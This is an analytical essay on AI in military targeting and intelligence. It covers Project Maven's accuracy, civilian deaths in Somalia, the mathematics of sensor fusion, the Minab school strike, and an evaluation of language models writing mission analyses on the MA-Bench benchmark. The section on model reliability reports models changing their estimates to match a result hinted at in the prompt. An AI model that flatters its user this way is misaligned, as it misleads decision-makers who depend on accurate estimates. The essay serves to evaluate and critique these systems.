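The published accuracy figures for Maven come from different tests, and the reports rarely define what they count. The earliest figures are from December 2017, when the team tested its algorithms on video from a ScanEagle, a small drone, over the Middle East. After a few days, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time. After just over a week and several updates, the figure was about 80 percent, according to a Defense One article that Deep Blue Horizon (2017) reposted. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites the same 80 percent. In new terrain, the first generation of models was less than 30 percent accurate, and at times less than 10 percent, according to Manson's book, which Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) cites at second hand.

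The best-known comparison, about 60 percent for Maven against 84 percent for human analysts, comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. Its author, Manson, told Hendrix that she began writing about Maven in about 2023, when the 18th Airborne Corps gave her an unclassified demonstration. The figures are therefore about three years old. Summaries of the report also differ on what the figures measure. In Nordot's version, the task was to identify a tank, while *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* refers to objects in general.

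The 60 percent is hard to interpret without the threshold and the number of false alarms. If it is recall, the operators could have raised it by lowering the threshold and accepting more false alarms, so it depends on the threshold as well as the model. The human figure is also an uncertain standard. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team struggled to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because it had no human baseline.

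The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) has since made a stronger claim without publishing a number. Its undated page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists objectives that NGA Maven has "successfully aided" military commands with, including improving Maven's models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance". This could mean that the models have reached human performance or that the agency is still working towards it. No measurement of Maven's accuracy from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public.

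The only count of false alarms comes from Ukraine, where Maven was still making ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed long after its deployment, according to *Point, click, destroy*. At that rate, assessing 1,000 square kilometres would produce 10,000 false alarms. A team of 20 reviewers who spent two minutes on each would need about two eight-hour days to clear them. The review does not date the count or give the number of correct detections, which is needed to calculate the system's precision.

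### Somalia before and after Maven

Accuracy figures cannot show whether a system led to more or fewer civilian deaths. Shabibi examined that question directly in a November 2026 analysis for Airwars and The Intercept. Manson reported that American special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia received Maven in December 2017. The developers had first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia, so unfamiliar terrain should have been less of a problem there than in the Philippines. Colin Carroll, Maven's integration lead, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than higher-profile American conflicts.

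The analysis compares alleged US strikes in the two years before Maven's arrival with those in the two years after. The first three rows below are from Bot Mutiny's account of it, and the last is a calculation from them:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
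| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed at 0.39, the 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 correspond to the increase in deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 in 64 to about 31 in 153 on the rounded figures, but this change is less certain because a gap that large would arise by chance roughly three times in ten even if the underlying risk had stayed the same.

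A before-and-after comparison also cannot isolate Maven's effect, because American policy changed at about the same time. Shortly before Maven's arrival, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration loosened those rules, let lower-level commanders approve strikes, and made more use of private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one. Maven could have done so too, since its goals include finding more targets and speeding up targeting.

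The think tank New America counted 48 strikes in Barack Obama's eight years, 219 in Trump's first four and 51 in Joe Biden's four, according to The Nation's *Trump’s Killing Spree in Somalia Is Just One Assault*. Strikes fell under Biden while the US military was expanding its use of Maven elsewhere, which suggests that policy strongly influenced the number of strikes.

The casualty records also have weaknesses. Much of the information on strikes before 2019 came from another organisation, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, so the way monitors gathered reports may have changed during the second period. Airwars' archived page *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths in the campaign since 2007, but the minimums in the new analysis add up to 104 for just four of those years. The new analysis may include strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility, which would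 explain the difference.

The US military's own count is far lower. In early 2020, US Africa Command maintained that hundreds of air strikes and raids over more than a decade had caused only two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in an air strike near El Buur in April 2018, four months after Maven arrived (The Intercept, 2020). An internal document obtained by The Intercept (2019) showed that the command had tracked 14 allegations in 2018, of which it judged two credible, and seven reports from the first half of 2019, in which at least 18 civilians were allegedly killed or wounded. The document and a former special operations commander's remarks suggested that the command might be counting all men of military age killed in strikes as combatants. If so, its figures would understate civilian deaths both before and after Maven.

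Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The reply, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no casualty or accuracy figures. The Intercept's article includes no response from the Pentagon.

To estimate Maven's own effect, researchers would need to know which strikes used it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses that. Without that information, they could compare Somalia with a country where strike policy changed in the same way but Maven was absent. Iraq and Syria would not work for this comparison because Maven arrived there in the same month.

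## Combining sources into one picture

A vehicle like the one near Barisha can be labelled correctly without analysts knowing who is inside. Fusion combines the label with other reports that may identify the occupants. The Maven Smart System (MSS) displays the feeds on one map, but the map alone does not establish whether two dots are the same lorry, or how strong two reports are as combined evidence. CSIS's description of MSS covers the feeds and the display but not the calculations behind them. Fusion software generally aligns reports in time and place, matches those about the same object, updates the estimate of what that object is, and stores the result.

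### From separate reports to one record

Suppose a drone photographs a lorry at a crossroads, and a few minutes later a listening station picks up a rocket unit's radio signal nearby. The software first converts both reports to the same clock and coordinates. A lorry at 60 km/h covers a kilometre a minute, so a clock that is 30 seconds slow can misplace it by 500 metres. The software also has to estimate how far the lorry drove between the photograph and the radio signal, and that estimate gets less certain with every minute between them.

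Next comes association, the decision about which reports concern the same object. A common test divides the distance between two positions by their combined error:

normalised gap = distance / √(σ1² + σ2²)

Here σ1 and σ2 are the typical errors of the two positions. If the photograph is accurate to 10 metres and the radio fix to 300, a distance of 400 metres is only 1.3 times the combined error, so the lorry may well be carrying the radio. If the other position came from a radar accurate to 20 metres, the same distance would be about 18 times the combined error, and the software would record two objects. Passing the test shows only that a match is possible, because every other vehicle within a few hundred metres of the radio fix would pass too.

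The software then updates the probability that the lorry is hostile and stores the result for the next program or person. If it stores only the label "hostile", the record won't show whether the probability was 80 or 99 percent, or whether it was based on one source or five.

### One report counted twice

The standard method for updating a belief is Bayes' rule. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 percent is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is:

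odds after a report = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely a report is if the object is hostile than if it is not. Suppose 1 percent of the lorries in an area are hostile, and a photograph and an intercept each have a likelihood ratio of 20.

| Evidence | Odds | Probability that the lorry is hostile |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| The photograph | 20 to 99 | 17% |
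| The photograph and an independent intercept | 20 × 20 = 400 to 99 | 80% |
| The photograph and a report that merely repeats it | 20 × 1 = 20 to 99 | 17% |

Two reports are independent in this sense if, once we know what the object really is, an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. A copy depends entirely on the original. Once the photograph has led to a report, that report is equally likely to be repeated whether or not the lorry is hostile, so the repetition has a likelihood ratio of 1 and adds no evidence. Software that counts the copy as new evidence will put the probability that the lorry is hostile at 80 percent when the right answer is 17 percent. If it counts the same report three times, it will put the probability at 99 percent.

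Even a small chance that one report copies another weakens their combined evidence. Suppose each source reports 80 percent of hostile lorries and wrongly reports 4 percent of harmless ones, which gives the ratio of 20. If there is a 10 percent chance that the later report is a copy, the two reports together support a probability of 55 percent, compared with 80 percent if they were certainly independent. If the chance of copying is one in two, the probability falls to 26 percent.

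Intelligence reports that repeat a single source rarely look like copies. An agency may share an intercept with an ally, then receive the ally's report based on it as apparent confirmation. A language model's summary can also hide a shared origin. In 2005, a presidential commission found that the American claim before the 2003 invasion of Iraq that the country had mobile biological weapons factories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball. His account had reached analysts in about a hundred reports.

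Every report therefore has to include its provenance, the record of where the information came from and what happened to it on the way. An analyst who receives only "two sources, hostile" cannot work out afterwards whether the answer is 80 percent or 17 percent.

### Methods for unknown dependence

Source-lineage tracking gives each original observation an identifier that stays attached through every translation, summary and merger. Before the software updates an estimate, it traces each report back to its origins and counts each observation once. If an informant later turns out to be a liar, the software can remove everything that came from him and recalculate the estimate.

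Secrecy makes lineage hard to trace. Agencies strip details from reports before sharing them, to protect their informants and methods, and those details are often the ones that would reveal a common origin. A coded identifier can partly solve this by showing that two reports share a source without revealing who it is, but it doesn't help with an anonymous post on social media. Lineage also misses influences that nobody recorded, such as two analysts consulting the same mistaken database entry or two AI models having the same blind spot.

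Where the lineage is unknown, software can combine reports cautiously. Simon Julier and Jeffrey Uhlmann introduced covariance intersection in 1997 for position estimates whose errors may be linked in some unknown way. Along one direction, the formula is:

1/σ² = w/σ1² + (1 − w)/σ2²

The software chooses a weight w between 0 and 1 that makes the overall error σ as small as possible. The ordinary formula for independent estimates has no weights and adds both terms in full, which is how it can count the same information twice. The cost of the caution depends on how different the two estimates are:

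| Two position estimates | Error if treated as independent | Error with covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|
| Both good to 100 m in every direction | 71 m | 100 m |
| One good to 20 m east–west and 200 m north–south, the other the reverse | 20 m | 28 m |

Covariance intersection gains nothing from a second estimate that is similar to the first. If the two estimates were in fact independent, the resulting search area is twice as large as necessary. The method keeps most of the benefit of combining estimates when they are complementary. It is safe only if neither input understates its error and both describe the same object.

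A similar rule for the lorry would give each of the two reports half its usual weight. The combined likelihood ratio would be √20 × √20 = 20, and the probability 17 percent. That is right if one report copies the other. If they are independent, it is much too low, and the force might ignore a real launcher. Tracking lineage takes more work, but it lets the software assign the full 80 percent when the reports are independent.

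### Explicit and learned fusion

In the methods described so far, an engineer states explicitly how reliable each source is and which sources may depend on each other. Anyone can inspect those assumptions, change one and see how the answer changes. But the answers depend on the assumptions being right, and nobody can write down every dependence among hundreds of feeds.

A learned fusion model instead takes several feeds at once and learns from past examples which combinations went with which answers. It can learn patterns that no engineer thought of, such as two sensors that tend to fail together in fog. It needs many examples in which all the feeds were present and someone later confirmed the correct answer, and such examples are rare in war. Analysts usually cannot tell how much each report contributed to the model's answer, so to withdraw a discredited report they have to run the model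 again without it. A model that never trained with a feed missing may then behave unpredictably.

A learned model's probabilities also depend on the base rate in its training data. Suppose half the lorries in the training set were hostile, and the model gives a new lorry a 95 percent probability of being hostile. That is odds of 19 to 1, and because the training set had even odds, the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 19. Where only 1 percent of lorries are hostile, the same evidence gives odds of 19 to 99, or a probability of about 16 percent. Engineers can correct for this if they know both base rates, but they often have to guess the rate in the field.

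A workable compromise is to let learned models turn raw sensor data into reports, then combine those reports using explicit rules. The rules still require an assumption about how the reports depend on each other, but people can see what that assumption is.

### Wrong matches and missing data

Suppose five lorries are close enough to the radio fix to have made the intercepted call, and each is equally likely to have made it. A lorry has a 17 percent probability of being hostile if it made the call and 1 percent if it didn't. Each lorry's overall probability of being hostile is therefore 0.2 × 17 + 0.8 × 1, or about 4 percent. Software that attaches the call to the nearest lorry will assign that lorry 17 percent. More careful methods keep several possible matches open until better evidence arrives, but ten calls with five candidates each allow nearly ten million combinations, so the software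 has to drop most of them early and may drop the true one.

Matching people is harder still, since a phone may pass to a brother and the same name can be spelled several ways. Suppose software compares a list of 1,000 wanted people with the records of a million residents, and wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. That is a billion comparisons and 10,000 false matches. False matches also tend to last, because once two men share a record, one man's calls and the other's journeys all count as evidence about the same suspect. Their data can be separated again only if the provenance of each item was recorded.

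Missing data causes an error that is harder to notice. Suppose there is an even chance that a launcher is hidden in a wood, and a drone with a clear view would spot it 90 percent of the time. If the drone sees nothing and false alarms are negligible, the chance falls to about 9 percent. But if cloud covered four-fifths of the wood, the chance falls only to 45 percent. A map with no marker on the wood looks the same in both cases. The record therefore has to distinguish "searched and found nothing" from "did not search", and state how much of the area the sensor could see. A target record also has to show whether anyone checked for civilians, because no mention of them may mean only that nobody did.

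### Old records and the school in Minab

Sensor reports on vehicles may be minutes old, but many records of buildings are years old. If 1 percent of military buildings passed to some other use each year, a list of 1,000 targets drawn from ten-year-old records would include almost 100 buildings that were no longer military. Most of those might be empty or used for storage, but a building with an outdated label in Minab, in southern Iran, was a school.

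On February 28, 2026, the first day of the American campaign, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the dead at more than 150, including at least 123 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. President Trump told reporters in March that Iran had done it (The Intercept, 2026). However, weapons analysts identified the fragments as parts of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*.

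The change of use is well documented. In 2013 the school building and a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps were part of one compound. The Washington Post used satellite pictures to date the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016, and found a play area visible on Google Earth as early as 2017 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Reuters found that the school also had a public website for years (*Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, The Business Standard). The Associated Press, also in The Philadelphia Inquirer, assessed that the school was within the same walled compound as the base. The Post and the Associated Press can both be right if the school's fence stood inside the compound's outer wall.

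An American analyst noted the changes in 2019, but in a digital tool with no link to the official targeting database, according to Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst's missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's reporting. Others reviewed the building several times in later years, but nobody updated the database. That database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and often relies on manual entry. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, wrote in 2020 that MIDB was "unable to meet current needs". Its replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule. MIDB also serves as the national database for no-strike lists, so if it records a school as a naval facility, the school looks like a target and a search for protected sites may not find it.

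The problem was not new. In the mid-2010s, some targeting data for Syria proved to be 10 or 20 years old. In 2017, the military set out to refresh several thousand outdated targets in North Korea, and updating the critical ones took more than a year. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon targeting adviser, called the Minab strike a failure of fundamental standards and told The Intercept that relying on outdated imagery was common.

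News organisations have traced the strike to outdated data, but no published official report has. The Pentagon began investigating in March, and in September Bloomberg reported accounts from officials involved in the investigation. These accounts are anonymous, but they agree with outsiders' independent satellite analysis. Days after the strike, NPR had already concluded from commercial satellite images that outdated targeting information might be to blame, according to Michigan Public's *Satellite images show Iran school strike hit more buildings than earlier reported* (2026). In October, Pentagon officials planned to withhold the report until after the midterm elections at the earliest, and they do not appear to have released it since.

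Intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders all reviewed the proposed target without catching the error, and they remained highly confident in the military label throughout, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, which recounts Bloomberg's investigation. If they all relied on the same database entry, this is the double-counting error again, because their agreement added no evidence about the building beyond that entry.

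How much the commanders knew is in dispute. Sources told CNN that the databases carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, from Straight Arrow News, reports that two of those sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that this contributed directly to the school strike. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) adds from the same CNN report that analysts had updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites for later. That order makes sense for air defences that move overnight, but it leaves buildings with the oldest labels. US officials neither confirmed nor denied CNN's account. It may be compatible with Bloomberg's, because staff could have trusted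 the label while their commanders saw a warning about its age. If the warnings did appear, people overrode a system that had the information needed to prompt a check.

AI's role is only partly known. War on the Rocks reports that Central Command used Claude through MSS to generate and prioritise the first day's targets. No published account establishes whether software proposed the school as a target or only copied an existing database entry into the plan. Officials told Bloomberg that some of the command's staff had relied too heavily on MSS and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* also states that there is no evidence Maven malfunctioned.

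Both positions can be true, because software can work as designed while its users expect a check that nobody built. Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, and a person familiar with them told Bloomberg that they had already found some anomalies. Such functions need evidence from outside the record under review, because another look at the school's database entry would have repeated the mistake. Recent satellite pictures or the school's own website would have been enough. In June, some targeting experts suggested automated checks against public sites such as Google Maps.

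### When an enemy arranges the agreement

Lineage tracking and fresh data help against accidents, but an enemy can deliberately feed the same false story to several separate sources, which is harder to detect. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to persuade Germany that the invasion would come at the Pas-de-Calais. They set out dummy landing craft to be seen from the air, staged radio traffic for German listeners, and had double agents report the story to their German handlers. A German analyst who checked whether the reports were copied from one another would have found no copying, because each report came separately from the Allied plan.

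Bayes' rule shows why agreement is such weak evidence in this case. With the 1 percent prior and three independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, the probability that an object is hostile is 99 percent. If there is also a 1 percent chance that the enemy has staged a harmless object so well that all three sources will report it as hostile, the probability falls to about 34 percent, using the same 80 and 4 percent reporting rates as before. All three sources would make this error by accident only about 6 times in 100,000, so even an unlikely deception becomes the main explanation for a false agreement. If the deception would fool every source, the probability cannot exceed about 50 percent, however many sources agree.

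More useful evidence comes from sources the enemy does not know about, or from signs that are hard to fake. Heat from a running engine is harder to imitate than the outline of a launcher, and a sensor pass at an unexpected hour may reveal a decoy that nobody has moved for a week. Analysts also have to ask who could have arranged for them to see each item, which requires a judgement about the enemy that they cannot make from sensor data alone.

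Suspicion can also lead to mistakes. An enemy may disguise a military site as a civilian one, and at a briefing in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth alleged that Iran was using schools to launch attacks. An analyst who expects such tricks could dismiss a real playground as fake. Here too, it is fair to ask how much effort the deception would take. Painting a football pitch takes an afternoon, but the school in Minab had its own entrance for about ten years and a public website for several.

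## Language models that read reports and define the problem

Fusion deals with things that have a position on a map. Headquarters also keep much of their knowledge in documents, such as orders, intelligence summaries, legal annexes and country studies. Language models, programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word, can read this material much faster than staff can. The Maven Smart System already uses them for this through Maven Threads. The CIA's OSIRIS platform summarises open-source reporting and lets analysts ask questions about it through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. The agency has also used AI to produce an intelligence report with no human involvement, possibly the first of its kind, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

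Errors can enter at every step of this work. Suppose staff in the brigade that has to stop enemy armour from crossing a river ask a model whether the eastern bridge can carry tanks. The software first searches the files for passages that resemble the question and gives the best matches to the model. The search may miss an engineer's report that refers to the bridge only by its map number. When the model then condenses the passages, it may shorten "probably carries 60 tonnes" to "carries 60 tonnes".

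If two reports disagree, the model can present both or pick one, and which one it picks may depend on the source as well as the content. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) describes how to isolate this effect by giving models equally plausible but conflicting facts attributed to different kinds of source, such as newspapers, governments and social media. A staff would want to know which kinds its model favours, because the model could choose an old official survey of the bridge over a villager's message that a pier cracked last week.

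Finally, the model drafts the mission analysis. If the draft leaves out the bridge's cracked pier, every course of action may send tanks over that bridge.

### Invented facts and false confidence

Researchers call an invented or unsupported statement a hallucination. War on the Rocks warned that frontier models (the most advanced available) hallucinated on roughly 27 to 85 percent of short factual questions in one test, and invented answers about nonexistent things up to 94 percent of the time. Those figures come from *HalluLens* (2025), by Bang, Ji and colleagues, and measure something narrower than the warning suggests.

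Bang and colleagues tested 13 models from 2024 on 5,000 questions drawn from Wikipedia, such as who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The models had no documents to consult, and the percentages count wrong answers only among the questions each model answered. Llama 3.1 405B, which had the 27 percent rate, declined 57 percent of the questions, so it answered about 12 percent of the whole set wrongly. The 85 and 94 percent rates are for two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, which were not frontier models even in 2024.

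Summarizing is easier for a model because the staff gives it a document to work from. Bang and colleagues cite a leaderboard that compares summaries of news articles with the articles. In December 2024, it listed hallucination rates of 1.5 percent for GPT-4o and 4.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even at the lower rate, a model that wrote one summary for every ten of the 6 million pages that go through Maven each day would produce 9,000 summaries a day containing something the pages did not support.

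News articles are also easy material, because each one is usually complete and consistent. FaithEval, another benchmark that Bang and colleagues describe, used documents with gaps and contradictions, which are common in intelligence files. When the documents did not contain the answer, models often confidently gave a wrong one. They also had substantial difficulty with subtle contradictions between documents.

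The closest tests to intelligence work come from cyber security, where analysts study hacking groups. *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2025) tested whether models' answers changed when identical prompts were repeated, and measured the models' calibration.

The review *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes an evaluation that tested models on three stages of an analyst's workflow, which were sorting material, searching it, and drafting a report. The models produced usable structure in the first two stages, but none wrote a report that analysts would accept on complex questions such as who was behind an attack. The review found no study of whether people who used such reports made better decisions.

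Johansson and Riihonen (2025) also found inconsistency in a simpler setting. In *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, they asked Microsoft's Copilot, then based on GPT-4 Turbo, which military documents would benefit from summaries. When they repeated the conversation on another day, they got a different list for no apparent reason. The same model summarised a handbook and a mission report well, and it kept the essential points through several changes of length and format.

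A model may also favour the answer its user wants. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) reports that the models most accurate under neutral prompts were often the most likely to change their estimates when the prompt hinted at a desired result, even though the data stayed the same. Choosing a model for its benchmark accuracy could therefore mean choosing one that is more easily biased by its prompt. Those experiments concerned data analysis, but planning prompts also contain many such hints, because they normally include the commander's initial guidance.

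### How MA-Bench tests a mission analysis

Checking each sentence of a summary cannot show whether the summary left something out. In *MA-Bench*, Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having military planners list in advance what a sound mission analysis should contain. The researchers work at Scale AI, an AI company, and Data Machines. Their benchmark is the most direct public measurement of how well language models do mission analysis, which is a step in military planning.

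The ten crises are fictional but use real countries and geography. Each comes as a packet of ten to twelve documents in the style of real staff papers, including an intelligence summary, an order, legal annexes and the commander's guidance. In one scenario, Gulf Guardian, the United States has declared a no-fly zone over the Cuban coast to protect civilians. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, which nobody has approved, and keep them separate from the protective operation. The packets are deliberately incomplete. Some reports are unconfirmed, and some figures from different originators disagree.

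The model receives the whole packet and writes a brief of at most 3,000 words under twelve headings. This setup has no search step, so a deployed model could also miss documents that the search software failed to retrieve.

Experts wrote 1,257 pass-or-fail requirements for the ten scenarios and sorted them into three tiers. Tier 1 covers what a single document states outright, such as the declaration of the no-fly zone. Tier 2 requires the model to put together facts from several places. Tier 3 covers judgements that appear in no document, such as how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government's position. Each requirement also has a weight:

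| Label | Weight | Number of items | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +9 | 484 | Leaving it out breaks the analysis |
| Important | +5 | 536 | Leaving it out materially weakens the analysis |
| Slightly important | +2 | 80 | Useful detail |
| Detrimental | −5 | 82 | A wrong move the staff could recover from |
| Critically detrimental | −9 | 75 | A wrong move that other credit should not offset |

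The first three labels cover things a brief should contain, and leaving one out counts as an omission. The last two cover specific errors. In one scenario, the intelligence summary attributes an action to an Iranian proxy with moderate confidence, and a brief that presents the attribution as confirmed loses nine points.

The formula for the score is:

score = (weights of requirements met − weights of wrong moves made) / total weight of all requirements

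Suppose a test has three requirements, with weights of 9, 5 and 2, and one wrong move that subtracts 5. A brief meets the first and third requirements but makes the wrong move. Its score is (9 + 2 − 5) / (9 + 5 + 2) = 6/16, or 0.375. Without the wrong move it would have scored 0.69. A perfect brief scores 1 and a blank page scores 0, so a brief scores worse than a blank page if its penalties exceed the weights of the requirements it meets.

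Another language model, GPT-5.6, grades the brief. It receives the brief and the experts' requirements, each with the correct answer attached, but not the packet. This stops it from producing its own analysis of the scenario, but it also can't detect an invented figure unless one of the requirements covers it.

### What the models left out

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty models. The best, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, scored 0.574. It got 62 percent of the items right, which includes credit for wrong moves it avoided, and met 59 percent of the requirements for what a brief should contain. Grok 4.6 scored 0.540, Claude Opus 5 0.514 and GPT-6 Astra 0.485. The weakest model scored 0.302.

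Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49 percent of those that drew on several facts and 33 percent of those that called for inference. They did best on constraints and restraints (72 percent) and worst on the commander's critical information requirements (31 percent), which are the things a commander still needs to find out before deciding. In the river example, a model would probably report the order to hold the bridges but could easily leave out the question of whether the river has a ford.

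The researchers classified almost 32,000 failures by searching the judge's explanations for keywords. About 60 percent were outright omissions, 8 percent were incomplete treatments and under 2 percent were incorrect or unsupported statements. The search left 28 percent unclassified, so the true share of omissions could be considerably higher. A judge without the packet would miss most invented claims, so the models may invent things more often than the low share of unsupported statements suggests.

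Briefs also contained three to five mistakes each on average, about two of them critical, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. GPT-6 Astra made the fewest, at 3.1 per brief, although four models scored higher overall. A headquarters that worries more about false statements than omissions might reasonably prefer Astra to the top-scoring model.

The researchers raised the reasoning setting of five models from low to high, which can make a model generate many times more intermediate text before it answers. This did not reliably improve scores, which changed by at most 0.08, rising for some models and falling for others.

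Claude Fable 5.1's content filter, which blocks output its developer considers dangerous, cut off all five of the model's briefs on one scenario and four of five on another. The text ended mid-sentence, so a reader could see that the brief was unfinished, but no message explained why. The researchers graded these briefs as they were, and excluding them raised the model's score from 0.428 to 0.510.

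### Why a reader misses an omission

Readers can easily miss an omission because nothing on the page shows it. In the Gulf Guardian scenario, one table listed seven governments that had offered help or agreed to receive refugees. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners". Every citation was genuine, so a reviewer who followed the usual advice to check the references could have approved a brief that didn't tell the staff which embassies to call.

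Missing inferences are even harder to spot. The same brief listed the Cuban government's weaknesses in one section and recommended releasing evidence about the killings in another. It never explained how protecting civilians would exploit those weaknesses, although it contained all the facts needed to reach that conclusion. A reader who already knew the argument might well fill in the missing step without noticing.

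To find an omission, a reviewer has to know what should be there, which usually means reading the packet. The ten packets average about 138,000 characters, or roughly 23,000 words. At 240 words a minute, an officer would need over an hour and a half to read one, compared with about 13 minutes for a 3,000-word brief. Careful review would therefore use up much of the time the model saved.

Comparing several briefs on the same packet could reveal some gaps with less work. Another of Claude Opus 5's briefs on Gulf Guardian named all seven governments, so reading the two side by side would have exposed the difference. Comparison would not reveal anything that all the briefs left out.

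### How much weight the results can bear

MA-Bench's biggest weakness is that no people took the same test. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues explain that a planning team needs a week or more to write one brief, so they spent the experts' time on requirements instead. As a result, nobody knows whether a human staff would have met 45, 62 or 90 percent of the requirements.

Models met 57 percent of the requirements that experts weighted as critically important, meaning that missing any one of them was supposed to break the analysis. An average scenario had about 48 of these, so a typical brief missed about 21. Either all the briefs were useless or the experts applied the label too freely. A few briefs written by real staffs would help show which is true.

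The word limit also accounts for part of the gap. It cut off the end of 255 of the 540 briefs in the main comparison, so some "omissions" may be text that the judge never received. Without the limit, the average score rose by about 0.1, and Claude Opus 5 moved from third place to first with 0.699. Even that score means a lot is missing, and longer briefs take more time to read. GPT-6 Astra wrote about 7,000 words when it had no limit.

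The four trained planners who graded the same 190 items often disagreed about what counts as a pass, and they split two against two on 26 items. Their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The judge matched the majority on 78 percent of the other 164 items, so it agreed with the planners about as well as they agreed with one another. A second judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, ranked the models in nearly the same order.

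The counts of wrong moves are less certain than the counts of omissions. On the critically detrimental items, the judge agreed with the planners' majority only 64 percent of the time. In their notes, the planners blamed a confusing rule under which a "pass" meant that the brief had made the mistake. If the marks are read by that rule, the planners found the mistake in about 9 percent of these cases and the judge in 45 percent, so the judge may have counted too many. The researchers corrected the wording of thirteen items before the main test, which may have reduced the problem.

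Commercial interests could also have influenced the results. Scale AI sells AI to the US military, and Meta, which makes the top-scoring model, Muse Spark, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025. Gemini also ranked Muse Spark first, which makes favouritism in the grading less likely. The researchers have published the packets, requirements, briefs and verdicts, so others can regrade them. With only ten scenarios, the margin of error is about 0.08 either way, too wide to separate models ranked next to each other.

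The packets are synthetic because real ones are too sensitive to use, and they cover one planning step in one country's doctrine. Real files could be harder because they would be longer and messier, and might contain deliberate enemy disinformation. The results are good evidence that current models leave out much of what planners ask for and are worse at inferring information than extracting it. They provide little evidence of how a model would compare with tired staff working overnight.

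### The intelligence agencies' own standard

US intelligence agencies already have written rules for sourcing and uncertainty. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons, Congress required reviews of how well analysts handled both. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, sets the criteria in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015). ODNI first issued the standards in 2007 and most recently revised them in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

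The directive covers the agencies' analytic products, so it applies more clearly to the intelligence summary in a planning packet than to the mission analysis that a staff writes from it. But it asks for several of the qualities that MA-Bench measures:

| What Directive 203 asks for | Closest result in MA-Bench |
|---|---|
| Separate intelligence from assumptions and judgements | In the section on known facts, briefs made 44% of the possible wrong moves |
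| State assumptions explicitly when an argument depends on them | Briefs met 42% of the requirements on assumptions |
| Identify critical information gaps | Briefs met 31% of the requirements on what the commander still needs to know |

ODNI gives analysts seven likelihood bands with fixed wording. "Likely" means 55 to 80 percent, for example, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99 percent. Analysts must also distinguish the likelihood of an event from their confidence in the evidence, and may not combine the two in one sentence. A summary can easily lose these distinctions. If a plan depends on three independent judgements that are each 70 percent likely, the chance that all three are right is only 34 percent. If a model rewrites all three as facts, the commander has no reason to prepare for the 66 percent chance that at least one is wrong.

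Under the directive's sourcing standard, analysts should cite a source and describe what affects its quality, including possible deception and whether old information is still current. A summary of the Minab target record that called the building a naval facility and accurately cited the database would still have failed this standard if it left out the age of the information.

Human analysts do not always meet the standard either. The National Intelligence University found that agencies struggled to apply the 2007 version because it did not define confidence levels, so analysts used the term inconsistently. A model trained or prompted with their reports could learn the same inconsistent usage.

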